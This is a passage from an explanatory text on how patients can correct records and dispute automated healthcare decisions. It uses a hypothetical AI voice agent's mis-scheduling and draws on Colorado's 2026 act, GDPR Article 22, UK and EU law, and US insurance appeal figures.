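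Suppose nobody corrects the note in the hypothetical case, and the clinic later refers the patient to a wound nurse. The claim might spread like this:

| Where it appears | What it says | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's scheduling note | "Patient declined 3 March" | An amendment based on the recording |
| Referral to the wound nurse | "Patient deferred post-operative review" | A replacement letter that identifies the false sentence |
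| AI summary in the family doctor's record | "Declined surgical follow-up" | A new summary, and a change to any code it added |
| Insurer's list of patients to contact | "Non-compliant with follow-up" | Removal of the label, and a notice to anyone the insurer told |
| AI briefing before the patient's next operation | "History of non-compliance" | A new briefing, after the other entries are right |

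By the last row, a misread question about a date has become a description of the patient's character. A surgeon who checks the briefing against the doctor's record and the insurer's list will find that all three agree, but only because they all come from the same phone call.

*My upcoming fistfight with Anthem for a correction* (deBronkart, 2020) is a patient's account of how his prescription insurer falsely told his doctor that he was "non-compliant". He spent 50 minutes on the phone, and nobody could tell him where the notice had come from. Staff can't correct a source they can't find, so every copied claim needs a link to the original entry.

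How far a correction reaches depends on how services share the record. Healthwatch Redbridge's *How are my NHS records managed?* (2025) explains that England has no single NHS record and that each service keeps its own. If the wound nurse only views the clinic's live record, the correction appears there at once, but if the nurse has a copy, somebody has to send the correction and somebody has to apply it. Likewise, correcting the London patient's GP record might not take him off the eye-screening list.

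When American patients ask each holder separately for a correction, a holder can refuse because it did not create the data. The insurer may decline to amend the clinic's referral for this reason. It is better to start with the clinic and ask it to notify the other holders, since section 164.526 requires providers and insurers that receive such a notice to amend their own copies. The patient can challenge the "non-compliant" label directly with the insurer, which created it.

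The clinic should send each recipient the false sentence along with the true one, because someone who reads only "the patient did not decline 3 March" may not find a label reading "non-compliant". It should also clear the false claim from any memory the voice agent keeps. The clinic must regenerate the AI briefing last, because if somebody does so while the insurer's label still stands, the software can pick up the old claim and write it back into the record under a new date.

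## The right to dispute an automated decision

Amending the note about 3 March corrects the record but leaves the visit on 14 April. To get an earlier date back, the hypothetical patient has to challenge the move itself. A *dispute* is a patient's challenge to an automated change or decision that calls for an answer. Patients often make several demands in one phone call, and a clinic can easily mistake one for another:

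| What the patient says | What it is | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "I never asked to move my visit. Put it back." | Dispute | A decision to restore the visit or leave it, with reasons |
| "Your phone system kept interrupting me." | Complaint | An apology, or a change to the service |
| "Why did my visit move?" | Request for an explanation | An account of what the system did |
| "The note about 3 March is false." | Request for a correction | An amended record |

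The label determines who deals with the call. If a receptionist logs the dispute as a complaint, it may go to a manager who has weeks to reply and can't open an appointment slot.

Patients also ask how they could get an earlier visit, which philosophers call a request for *recourse*. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain that recourse aims to change a future decision and assumes the past one was sound, whereas a dispute aims to change the past decision. A scheduler who responds to the dispute by offering a place on the cancellation list treats it as a request for recourse, and the patient then has to ask as a favour for something they already had.

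### Enough to reopen a decision, enough to overturn it

Scholars call a decision's capacity to be challenged *contestability*. Huang and Grote define it as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish two standards of proof. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires the information to meet only the triggering standard.

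In the hypothetical case, the clinic should review the move once the patient says they only rang to check the time, and should reverse it based on the recording of the call. Only the clinic has access to that recording, so if it requires proof before a review, the patient has to produce evidence they cannot get.

The standard for triggering a review can be very low because a review is cheap. Suppose listening to the recording takes three minutes, or $1.50 of staff time at the rate used earlier for transfers, and wrongly delaying the post-operative visit does $900 of expected harm. If a review always finds and fixes the error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1.50 ÷ 900, or about 0.17%. For a routine check-up with $30 at stake, the threshold is 5%. When a patient rings to say they never asked for a change, the chance of error will usually exceed both thresholds, so the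 clinic should review the change on the patient's word alone.

The standard for overturning an automated decision should depend on who loses if the clinic gets it wrong. If a slot on 4 March is free, the clinic loses little by giving it to a patient who did ask to move and has forgotten. If another patient would have to give up a visit, staff should listen to the recording before overturning the decision.

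### Why an explanation may not be enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual kinds of explanation don't give people sufficient grounds to overturn an automated decision, though researchers have often assumed that people can challenge a decision once it is explained to them.

Their argument starts from something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the clinic's software needs to know whether a caller wants to move a visit. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect decision would always equal *y*. Since *y* is hidden, the decision-maker relies on *x*, the facts about the person, and sets a threshold *τ* for how likely a yes has to be. The best available decision is then:

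d(x) = 1 if P(y = 1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The software doesn't know the true probability or always have the true facts. It uses its own estimate, p̂, and the facts as recorded, x̃:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

An automated decision can be wrong because the estimate behind it is bad, the recorded facts are false, or those facts leave out something important.

Most explanation methods describe how the software's output would change if the inputs changed. A *counterfactual explanation* might tell an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned $5,000 more. Another method, LIME, uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs to approximate the software's behaviour on cases close to the applicant's. Suppose LIME shows that requesting a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That seems backwards. If it is, the software must be making a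 mistake about someone similar, but it may still be right about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this result for three explanation methods and give counterexamples in which the explanation looks wrong but the decision is correct. Since most predictive software makes some errors, an error in a similar case is only weak evidence that the disputed decision is wrong.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

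- **Incorrect facts.** The person shows that a recorded fact is false and that the software would have decided differently with the true one. To find this out, people need to see their data and try the software with corrected inputs.
- **Overruling evidence.** The person supplies a relevant fact that the software never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay, for example.
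- **Predictive multiplicity.** Other models, built in the same way and equally accurate overall, disagree about this person.

For predictive multiplicity, the paper derives a minimum chance of error:

chance that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share of models answering yes, share answering no)

Whichever answer is right, the models that gave the other one are wrong. The chance that a model picked at random from the group is wrong is therefore at least the share of models that gave the less common answer.

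### Testing the argument on the moved visit

Suppose the patient asks why the visit moved, and the clinic replies, "Our system recorded that you asked to reschedule." The patient now knows exactly what to dispute, so this explanation looks like a counterexample to the paper.

It works in scheduling because the patient already knows the hidden fact *y*, which is whether they wanted to move the visit. A loan applicant can't know for certain today that they will repay in five years. An explanation that reveals what the software concluded about the patient's wishes can therefore trigger a review at once. The patient's word still doesn't prove the error, because a patient who changed their mind could say the same thing. The clinic needs the recording to tell the two cases apart, so the paper's conclusion still holds at the overturn standard.

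The explanation also has to include the information that is wrong. "If 14 April had been full, you would have got 21 April" could be an accurate counterfactual explanation and still not reveal the error. Huang and Grote describe the same problem with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts. She will discover the mistake only if the explanation happens to include that figure, and they conclude that the bank should check its record with her. A clinic can do the same by texting the patient both dates, as described earlier.

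The other kinds of evidence would apply if the case were different. If speech recognition had turned "check my appointment" into "change my appointment", the transcript would contain an incorrect fact. Staff could correct it from the audio and see whether the software still rescheduled the appointment. A discharge letter with a request for a visit in early March would be overruling evidence. It would matter even if the patient had asked for a later date, because a careful scheduler would then have checked with the surgeon.

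To test for predictive multiplicity, the vendor could run the transcript through ten comparable models. If seven classified the call as a question and three as a request to reschedule, one of them picked at random would have at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this call. That is ample reason for a review, but the recording would be better evidence of what the patient wanted. The calculation also depends on the inputs being right. If the transcript wrongly contained "change", all ten models might agree on the wrong answer, and the calculated minimum chance of error would be zero.

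Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the decision-maker wants to get the answer right by its own standards. A clinic usually does, because it gains nothing from seeing a patient on the wrong day. But a clinic with no free slots, or one worried about a lawsuit, may prefer not to open the recording. Huang and Grote assume a conflict of interest and warn that an organisation may pick whichever true explanation suits it. They propose letting people ask the software several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the subject. They accept that this would cost money and that unlimited questions could expose private data. A scheduler with access to the recording can do the case worker's job when a patient disputes a moved visit, but a dispute over a place on a waiting list that software ranks by predicted need would require more expert help.

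### Overbooking, a decision patients never hear about

Patients can only dispute decisions they know about. Clinics can use predictions of missed visits to decide which patients to double-book, and a patient in a shared slot has no obvious way to find out.

Suppose a clinic books two patients at 9:00. If each has a 40% chance of not attending, both will turn up 36% of the time, compared with 81% if each has a 10% chance. Software that tries to keep doctors busy and waits short will therefore put the patients with the highest predicted risk in shared slots. A patient who never misses a visit, but resembles people who do, may be given one. In the first example, that patient has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there too.

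*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) studied this at a large American specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher rate of missed visits. It found that the standard method would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. When the software also had to minimise the racial gap in waiting times, the gap disappeared without a significant increase in cost. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, separates the prediction from the scheduling, so a clinic can keep an accurate prediction and change how it uses it. For example, it could phone patients at high risk of missing a visit, as the hospital staff described earlier did, instead of giving them shared slots.

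Both papers predate today's voice agents, but the arithmetic is the same whatever software makes the prediction. To patients in the waiting room, the result looks like a busy morning, so they have no reason to ask for an explanation. A right to one on request does little unless the clinic tells them in advance that it double-books some slots based on their attendance records.

Even a patient who received that notice could see only their own wait. Huang and Grote separate contestability from *justification*, which concerns whether an organisation should use a model on a whole population at all, and where the burden of proof falls on the organisation. A racial gap in waiting times is mainly a question of justification, since moving one patient to a better slot would leave the gap in place. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with 14 experts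 on regulating and designing AI to make a related distinction between individual and collective challenges, and between challenges in and out of court. For overbooking, the most practical challenge is probably collective and out of court, with a patients' group asking the clinic to publish average waits by ethnicity.

### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado has passed a law that gives people a right to dispute some automated decisions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official page for Senate Bill 26-189, the bill was introduced on 1 May and passed the Senate 34–1 and then the House 57–6 on 9 May. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the legislature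 dropped the earlier law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and its requirement for annual impact assessments.

The new act covers software that materially influences a *consequential decision*, meaning one about access to services in certain fields, including healthcare. Under the signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the deployer has duties at three points:

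1. Before using the software for such a decision, it gives people notice. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision with an adverse outcome, it describes the decision and the software's role in plain language and explains the person's rights.
3. If the person asks, it explains how to correct inaccurate personal data and offers "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

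A review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also have training, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

This definition is demanding. In the hypothetical case, a receptionist who read only the software's summary of the call would not meet it, because the recording is the primary evidence. A Cigna doctor who signed a denial without opening the file would not meet it either, despite having the authority to override PxDx.

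Under the definition, the reviewer can be the same person who approved the original decision. The act sets no deadline for the review. If the hypothetical call took place on 20 February, a clinic subject to these duties could wait until 22 March to send its notice, almost three weeks after the original visit.

The right to correct data also has limits, because it excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A patient could correct the false claim that they declined the 3 March appointment, or a visit wrongly marked as missed, but not the no-show score that the software calculated from that visit.

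### Most Colorado clinics are exempt

The act also exempts the organisations most likely to make these mistakes. Its notice, correction and review duties don't apply to organisations that HIPAA covers, except in employment decisions. A typical Colorado clinic therefore doesn't have to give the hypothetical patient a review under this act. Vendors are also exempt for the services they provide to such a clinic.

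An exempt clinic has to give patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include with its other notices. If the software decides whether a patient qualifies for financial help, the clinic must also describe the decision and the data used, and tell the patient how to ask for a correction and, where applicable, a human review. If the software delays a patient's wound check by six weeks, the clinic has to give only the general notice.

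Lawmakers may have thought HIPAA already regulated these organisations enough. HIPAA lets patients request amendments to their records, but that right doesn't help them dispute a bad decision that was recorded accurately.

Some patients keep the full rights. A provider is exempt only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a patient in Denver could have stronger rights against a video clinic in Utah than against a local surgeon. Providers not covered by HIPAA, such as some that accept only cash, also have to comply. Public hospitals may not have to, because the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments to be outside the act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

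The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing law on their use of algorithms. Another Colorado measure, HB26-1139, concerns insurance reviews, so it doesn't cover appointment scheduling at clinics either.

### Whether a six-week delay is routine scheduling

For a provider without the exemption, such as the video clinic in Utah, the patient's rights depend on whether moving the visit was a consequential decision. The act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that do not materially influence access to a service. Its examples are routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage.

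Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) summarises the state's August draft rules as excluding scheduling, routing and triage without conditions. The exclusion in the signed act is narrower. Its condition comes before the examples, so the natural reading is that scheduling is excluded only when it has no material influence on access. A clinic could answer that lawmakers listed scheduling because they thought it harmless, and that "routine" describes the kind of task, regardless of its effect on a particular patient.

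Software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by classifying somebody. The agent's misclassification of the call was the only reason for the move, so it easily meets that part of the test.

It is harder to say whether the move affected access. The patient still has a visit, and the act's definition of an adverse outcome mentions delay only in connection with prices and other terms, but the definition also includes decisions that materially restrict access to a service. A post-operative visit is meant to find problems while they are still easy to treat, and a visit on 14 April is too late to do that for an infection in early March. The delay therefore restricts access to the service the surgeon ordered and should fall outside the exclusion for routine scheduling. The exclusion would probably cover moving a yearly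 check-up by the same six weeks. No court has settled the question, because the act has not yet taken effect.

Two other exclusions depend on how much authority the software has. The act leaves out tools that a person uses solely to summarise or route information for human review. This would cover an AI receptionist that only takes messages, as Emma did at Gordon House. The act also leaves out conversational systems that give information or answer questions, provided nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. Under that exclusion, the hypothetical agent could read out the time of the visit. The exclusion would be harder to claim if a clinic configured the agent to postpone post-operative visits.

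### The Colorado rules in December 2026

The Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors that decide whether a review is commercially reasonable include potential harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. An organisation that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. A provider would struggle to show that spending three minutes reviewing a recording was too expensive when the patient might have an infected wound.

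The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has sued over the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption, which would be until 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

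Patients can't enforce the act themselves, because it creates no new right to sue. The attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, noted that the department had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least a year's delay. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations urged the department to strengthen the rules.

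Much of the argument over the drafts was about when a person's decision is really the software's. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), under the October draft the law presumes that the software materially influenced a decision if the person saw its output and then made a matching decision. Under one version of the August draft, an organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that the person had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). This is close to Green's suggestion that people make a preliminary decision first, and would give organisations a legal reason to follow that suggestion.

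Other parts of the drafts would suit appointments well. The October draft required organisations to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. If an appointment had been moved, that could mean holding the old slot. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), an organisation would not comply with the August draft if it couldn't accurately explain the main reasons for an adverse outcome. A provider would then need to find out from its vendor why the agent had treated a question as a request.

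Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing also disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome. Quality is the better test for a single dispute, because a careful reviewer who hears the patient ask for 14 April should leave the visit on that date.

### Article 22 in the European Union

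Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person gives explicit consent, but sets stricter conditions for health data. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

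Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have widened the reach of Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit agency's score could be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a clinic where a receptionist follows whatever the software recommends. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If Article 22 applied, a patient could presumably demand the same kind of explanation for a rescheduled appointment.

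The hypothetical agent acted alone, so the decision was solely automated. It is less certain that the effect was significant enough. Guidelines from European data protection authorities list access to health services among the areas where decisions can have a significant effect, which supports counting a six-week delay to a wound check. Moving a check-up by two days would hardly qualify, nor would 15 extra minutes in a waiting room.

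Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Article 22 should also entitle people to the kinds of evidence their paper describes, including the chance to try the software with different inputs. They present this as an arguable reading, but the two rulings don't go that far.

### Britain's 2025 act and the EU AI Act

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles allow more automated decisions than before, as long as people can get information about a decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, so the rules would still apply if a receptionist approved every change without looking.

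The act keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data. An organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. An entry for a post-operative visit shows that the patient has had surgery, so it is probably health data. If a six-week delay counts as significant, a British clinic may need explicit consent before it lets an agent make that change alone. Removing a patient from a waiting list for not answering a text is even more likely to count as significant, because the patient loses their place.

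The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to *high-risk* uses. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign competent staff to do so. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. In healthcare, the high-risk list includes the pricing of health insurance, the triage of emergency patients and public bodies' decisions about eligibility for services. It doesn't include booking ordinary appointments.

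Even the listed uses have more time to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk list, so patients will probably get little from it before those duties apply.

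The laws therefore treat two changes to an appointment as follows:

| Law | Check-up moved by two days | Post-operative visit moved by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act, clinic under HIPAA in the state | Exempt | Exempt |
| Colorado's act, provider without the exemption | Not covered | Probably covered, but open to argument |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Plausibly covered if no person took part |
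| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not covered | Plausibly covered if no person took a meaningful part |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered, unless the system also does something on the high-risk list |

### Should routine scheduling be exempt?

The main argument for exempting scheduling is its volume. A clinic that makes 200 changes a day would have to send 200 legal notices, nearly all to patients who wanted the change. Patients would soon stop reading them and might miss the one that mattered. A phone call can also fix a wrong date in minutes, while Colorado's act gives organisations 30 days just to explain a decision. Some clinics might stop offering online rebooking, which many patients like, if every change required a formal process.

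A right to dispute automated decisions could also hold software to a higher standard than people. Receptionists have always moved visits, sometimes wrongly, and patients have had no legal right to a second opinion. Huang and Grote acknowledge a similar worry about rights to explanation.

A receptionist's mistake usually affects one patient, and the receptionist may remember the call, but a voice agent that misinterprets a common question can make the same mistake with every caller who asks it. Patients also have less chance to object during the call if the agent never tells them how it interpreted their words. These differences justify some extra protection, at least where the software makes the change itself.

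A blanket exemption also applies equally to a flu jab and a cancer scan. If the law exempts whatever is "routine", the clinic will normally decide what counts as routine, usually before anyone knows whether the delay did harm.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a further reason to offer a review. He argues that accurate systems can still lose public acceptance, and that people need a "credible second look" with an impartial reviewer and a real remedy. His argument is mostly about governments and large platforms. It applies better to a hospital that controls the only waiting list for an operation than to a booking system, which few patients think of as an authority over them.

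Basing the exemption on consequences would make more sense. A patient could have a right to be notified and to have the change reviewed when software moves a visit past the latest date a clinician has set, cancels it without a replacement, or removes the patient from a waiting list. If six of the clinic's 200 daily changes met one of these conditions, staff would have to send six notices and check at most six recordings. At three minutes per recording, the checks would take up to 18 minutes. The review should happen the same day, while the slot might still be saved. Other changes could stay exempt, as long as patients could still ring a person to fix them.

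But many calendars don't contain the latest safe date. BCG's consultants found that some scheduling rules exist only in the memory of experienced staff. Clinicians would have to enter the date when they ordered a visit, which takes a few seconds each time. The agent could then use the same date to avoid offering 14 April in the first place.

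## What appeal figures show, and what they hide

A right to dispute an automated change protects only the patients who use it. To find out how well it works, a clinic would have to count both the disputes and the wrong changes that nobody disputed. The scheduling studies and vendor reports described above contain neither count. The nearest English figure, from the news aggregator Head Topics' *Record 134,000 Complaints Against GPs as NHS Faces Staff Shortages*, is 134,501 written complaints about GPs in 2024–25. Appointment availability was one of the main concerns, but a patient who complains that no appointments are free isn't disputing a particular change.

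The closest large set of data is on insurance appeals in the United States, because federal rules require many insurers to report their denials and the outcomes of appeals. An insurance denial is a different kind of decision from a moved appointment, but the figures raise the same problem of interpretation.

### Denials and appeals in American insurance

Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, which means they must approve care before the patient receives it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses these decisions. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) gives figures for refusals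 to pay after the patient has had the care, under plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers one type of request: admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The report includes 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

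| Decision | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million of 52.8 million (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Government-run Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 of 260,986 (27.6%) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |
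| HealthCare.gov plans, claims from providers in the insurer's network, 2024 | 85 million of 451 million (19%) | 0.3% | About 35% | 0.1% |

The 80.7% includes partial reversals. The last row is approximate because KFF says that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its published counts work out to 63%.

Reversal rates vary partly because insurers deny claims for different reasons. Only 5% of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials were about medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim. An appeal is unlikely to help with a true duplicate. But rates also vary within Medicare Advantage. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* compares denials from the same month at three insurers, which reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient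 rehabilitation. The American Hospital Association says reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. A patient who has heard that four in five appeals succeed could therefore be far too hopeful about their own.

### The 90% figure in the nH Predict case

A figure of 90% has circulated online as the error rate of an insurer's AI. It comes from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that patients' families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

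The software, nH Predict, is made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff had a strong reason not to override the prediction.

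The families allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, these rates would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980.

HHS OIG's data are better evidence than the allegation. They show that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own. An insurer that reverses almost every denial patients appeal has a problem with its first reviews, whatever part software played in them. The figures don't show how large a part nH Predict played, because they count decisions, not uses of the tool.

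Since 2023, UnitedHealth has publicly said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In its formal answer of March 2025, the company raised 23 defences, which the families list in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). One of them, exhaustion, is the argument that patients must use up their appeals before they sue. If the court accepted it, the rarity of appeals would protect the insurer from the lawsuit as well as from paying for the care.

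Two claims survive, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025). They depend on promises in plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, as Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth wanted the court to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace physicians.

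The US District Court for the District of Minnesota later gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. By the end of September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether the allegations were true.

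### Whether successful appeals show that most decisions are wrong

A reversal rate of 80% or 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. It would show that most of the insurer's decisions were wrong only if every reversal corrected an error, appealed denials were representative of all denials, and denials were representative of all decisions.

Reversals don't always correct errors. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify it. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* reproduces a statement in which the insurers' trade group AHIP blames most denials on incorrect or incomplete claims, duplicates and services that plans don't cover. An insurer that pays once a missing scan arrives may have been right to refuse the first time, although the patient still had to wait. An insurer may also give in because paying is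 cheaper than arguing. A receptionist could move a patient back to 3 March to end an unpleasant call, without listening to the recording, and that reversal would not be evidence of an error.

A failed appeal can hide a wrongful denial. The Cigna patient with the disputed vitamin D test lost an appeal, but an outside doctor later found in his favour. HealthCare.gov patients took only 4% of upheld denials to an outside reviewer, so most mistakes of this kind would go undetected.

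The larger difficulty is the denials that nobody appealed. Patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when the evidence is on their side, which would make the remaining denials less likely to be wrong. But some people with excellent cases never appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can. Appeal figures alone can't show which effect is stronger. If *a* is the share of denials that somebody appeals and *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

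a × r ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

This generously assumes that every appeal is decided correctly. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, *a* is 0.115 and *r* is 0.807, so between 9% and 98% of denials were wrong. The figures alleged in the nH Predict case give a range of 0.2% to almost 100%.

Even the top of that range covers only denials. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92% of requests in full, so most of their decisions could be wrong only if they wrongly approved a lot of care. Patients don't appeal approvals, so appeals can't reveal those errors either.

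### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic's software makes 10,000 changes to appointments, of which 200 are wrong. Patients dispute 10 of the wrong changes and 10 correct ones. Staff reverse 8 of the wrong changes that were disputed and keep the other 12 disputed changes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 8 reversals ÷ 20 disputes | 40% |
| Error rate | 200 wrong changes ÷ 10,000 changes | 2% |
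| Share of errors put right | 8 reversals ÷ 200 wrong changes | 4% |

A manager who has only the dispute log could mistake the 40% for an error rate and think the software is twenty times worse than it is. The manager could also see that staff reversed only 8 changes in 10,000 and conclude that the software is nearly perfect, even though 192 patients still have a wrong change. The 4% may also be too high. If other patients had already taken three of the eight original slots and the clinic found nothing equivalent, it restored only five patients' positions, or 2.5%.

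The clinic can't work out the second and third measures from its log, because the same 20 disputes could come from very different software:

| Wrong changes that nobody disputed | Reversal rate | Error rate | Share of errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 190 | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,990 | 40% | 20% | 0.4% |

### What a random audit adds

To tell these cases apart, the clinic needs a *random audit of undisputed changes*. Staff randomly select changes that nobody challenged and check each one against the call recording. Checking the calendar and the notes is not enough, because in the hypothetical case both supported the wrong date.

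In the invented clinic, patients left 9,980 changes undisputed. Suppose staff check 500 of them and find 10 errors, or 2%. That suggests about 200 errors among all the undisputed changes. Adding the 10 disputed errors gives about 210, of which the clinic corrected 8, or about 4%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for undisputed errors runs from roughly 100 to 360, and the share corrected could be anywhere from 2% to 7%. Even at 7%, disputes correct very few of the clinic's errors.

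At three minutes per recording, 500 checks take 25 hours. A clinic that makes 200 changes a day would take 50 working days to reach 10,000, so the audit would take half an hour a day. If staff found no errors in the 500, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 wrong changes in the 10,000.

The selection has to be random. If staff check only the changes the software rated as uncertain, they will miss errors like the hypothetical one, which it rated with high confidence. A random 5% may also include very few post-operative visits, so the clinic should check every delay to those visits and keep that count separate from the general sample.

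The inspector general did a similar review of insurance for a 2022 report, examining a random sample of prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's data for the same year show insurers reversing more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. Using the reversal rate to estimate the share of wrong denials would therefore have given a figure about six times too high. But 13% of millions of denials affects many patients, few of whom appealed.

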